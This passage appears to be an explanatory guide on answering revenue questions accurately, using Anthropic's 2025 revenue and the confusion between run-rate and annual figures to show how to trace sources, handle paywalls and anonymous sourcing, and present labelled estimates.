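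This reply would be acceptable: "Anthropic has not published its revenue for 2025. The company says its run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of the year." Both sentences are true and the second has a clear source. But a user who doesn't know what "run-rate" means may conclude that Anthropic earned about $9 billion in 2025.

A better reply would estimate the figure and explain the estimate: "Anthropic has not published its 2025 revenue, but it was probably between $4 billion and $5 billion. In January, The Information reported a forecast that implies about $4.5 billion, and the run rates reported for the start, middle and end of the year imply a similar total. Some articles give $10 billion, but that seems to be the run rate at the end of the year, which is much higher than the revenue for the whole year. Anthropic has sent regulators a draft prospectus. If the company makes the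 prospectus public, it should contain the actual figure."

The good reply separates what the company has published from what outsiders have inferred. It also explains the conflicting number, which the user is likely to find in any search. The range contains the $4.6 billion that Anthropic later filed, but anyone who writes a sample reply now already knows the answer, so this doesn't show how well the method would work on other companies.

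Since October 26, most users have not needed the history of the wrong figure. One sentence is enough: "Anthropic's prospectus gives its 2025 revenue as $4.6 billion."

### Costs and limits

Tracing the $10 billion figure to its origin means opening about half a dozen pages and doing some arithmetic, which is too much work for a figure mentioned in passing. It is easier to justify when money depends on the answer. If the supplier who could lose $150,000 on a bad credit decision estimates that an hour of tracing has a 1% chance of preventing the loss, that hour is worth $1,500 on average.

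Models can open pages much faster than people can, but paywalls stop both. Bloomberg's March story, for example, cuts off after its opening paragraphs for readers without a subscription. A reader or model that can reach only a second-hand report should name both that report and the original, as Reuters did with The Information. Sometimes the last step is to request a document from the company or buy one from a credit agency, which a person could do but a chatbot could only suggest.

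Some sources have to stay anonymous. The people who gave Bloomberg the $19 billion run rate asked not to be named because the information was private, and employees who leak such figures may lose their jobs. A reader then can't complete the first step, because only the reporter knows whether the source was in a position to know. A rule against all anonymous sources would exclude the formula for the run rate, which has no better public source. A report is more useful if it keeps such information and says that it comes from unnamed people.

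Tracing a figure can also lead to a page that cites no source. If the supplier's customer is a furniture maker and the only published revenue figure comes from such a page on a directory site, the accurate answer is that the company's revenue is not public. The model can still help the supplier decide by giving an estimate. If the company has about 400 employees and similar firms take in $100,000 to $300,000 per employee, its revenue is probably between $40 million and $120 million. The model should call this its own estimate and show the calculation, so that the supplier can correct it if they know, for example, that the factory has just laid off half its staff.
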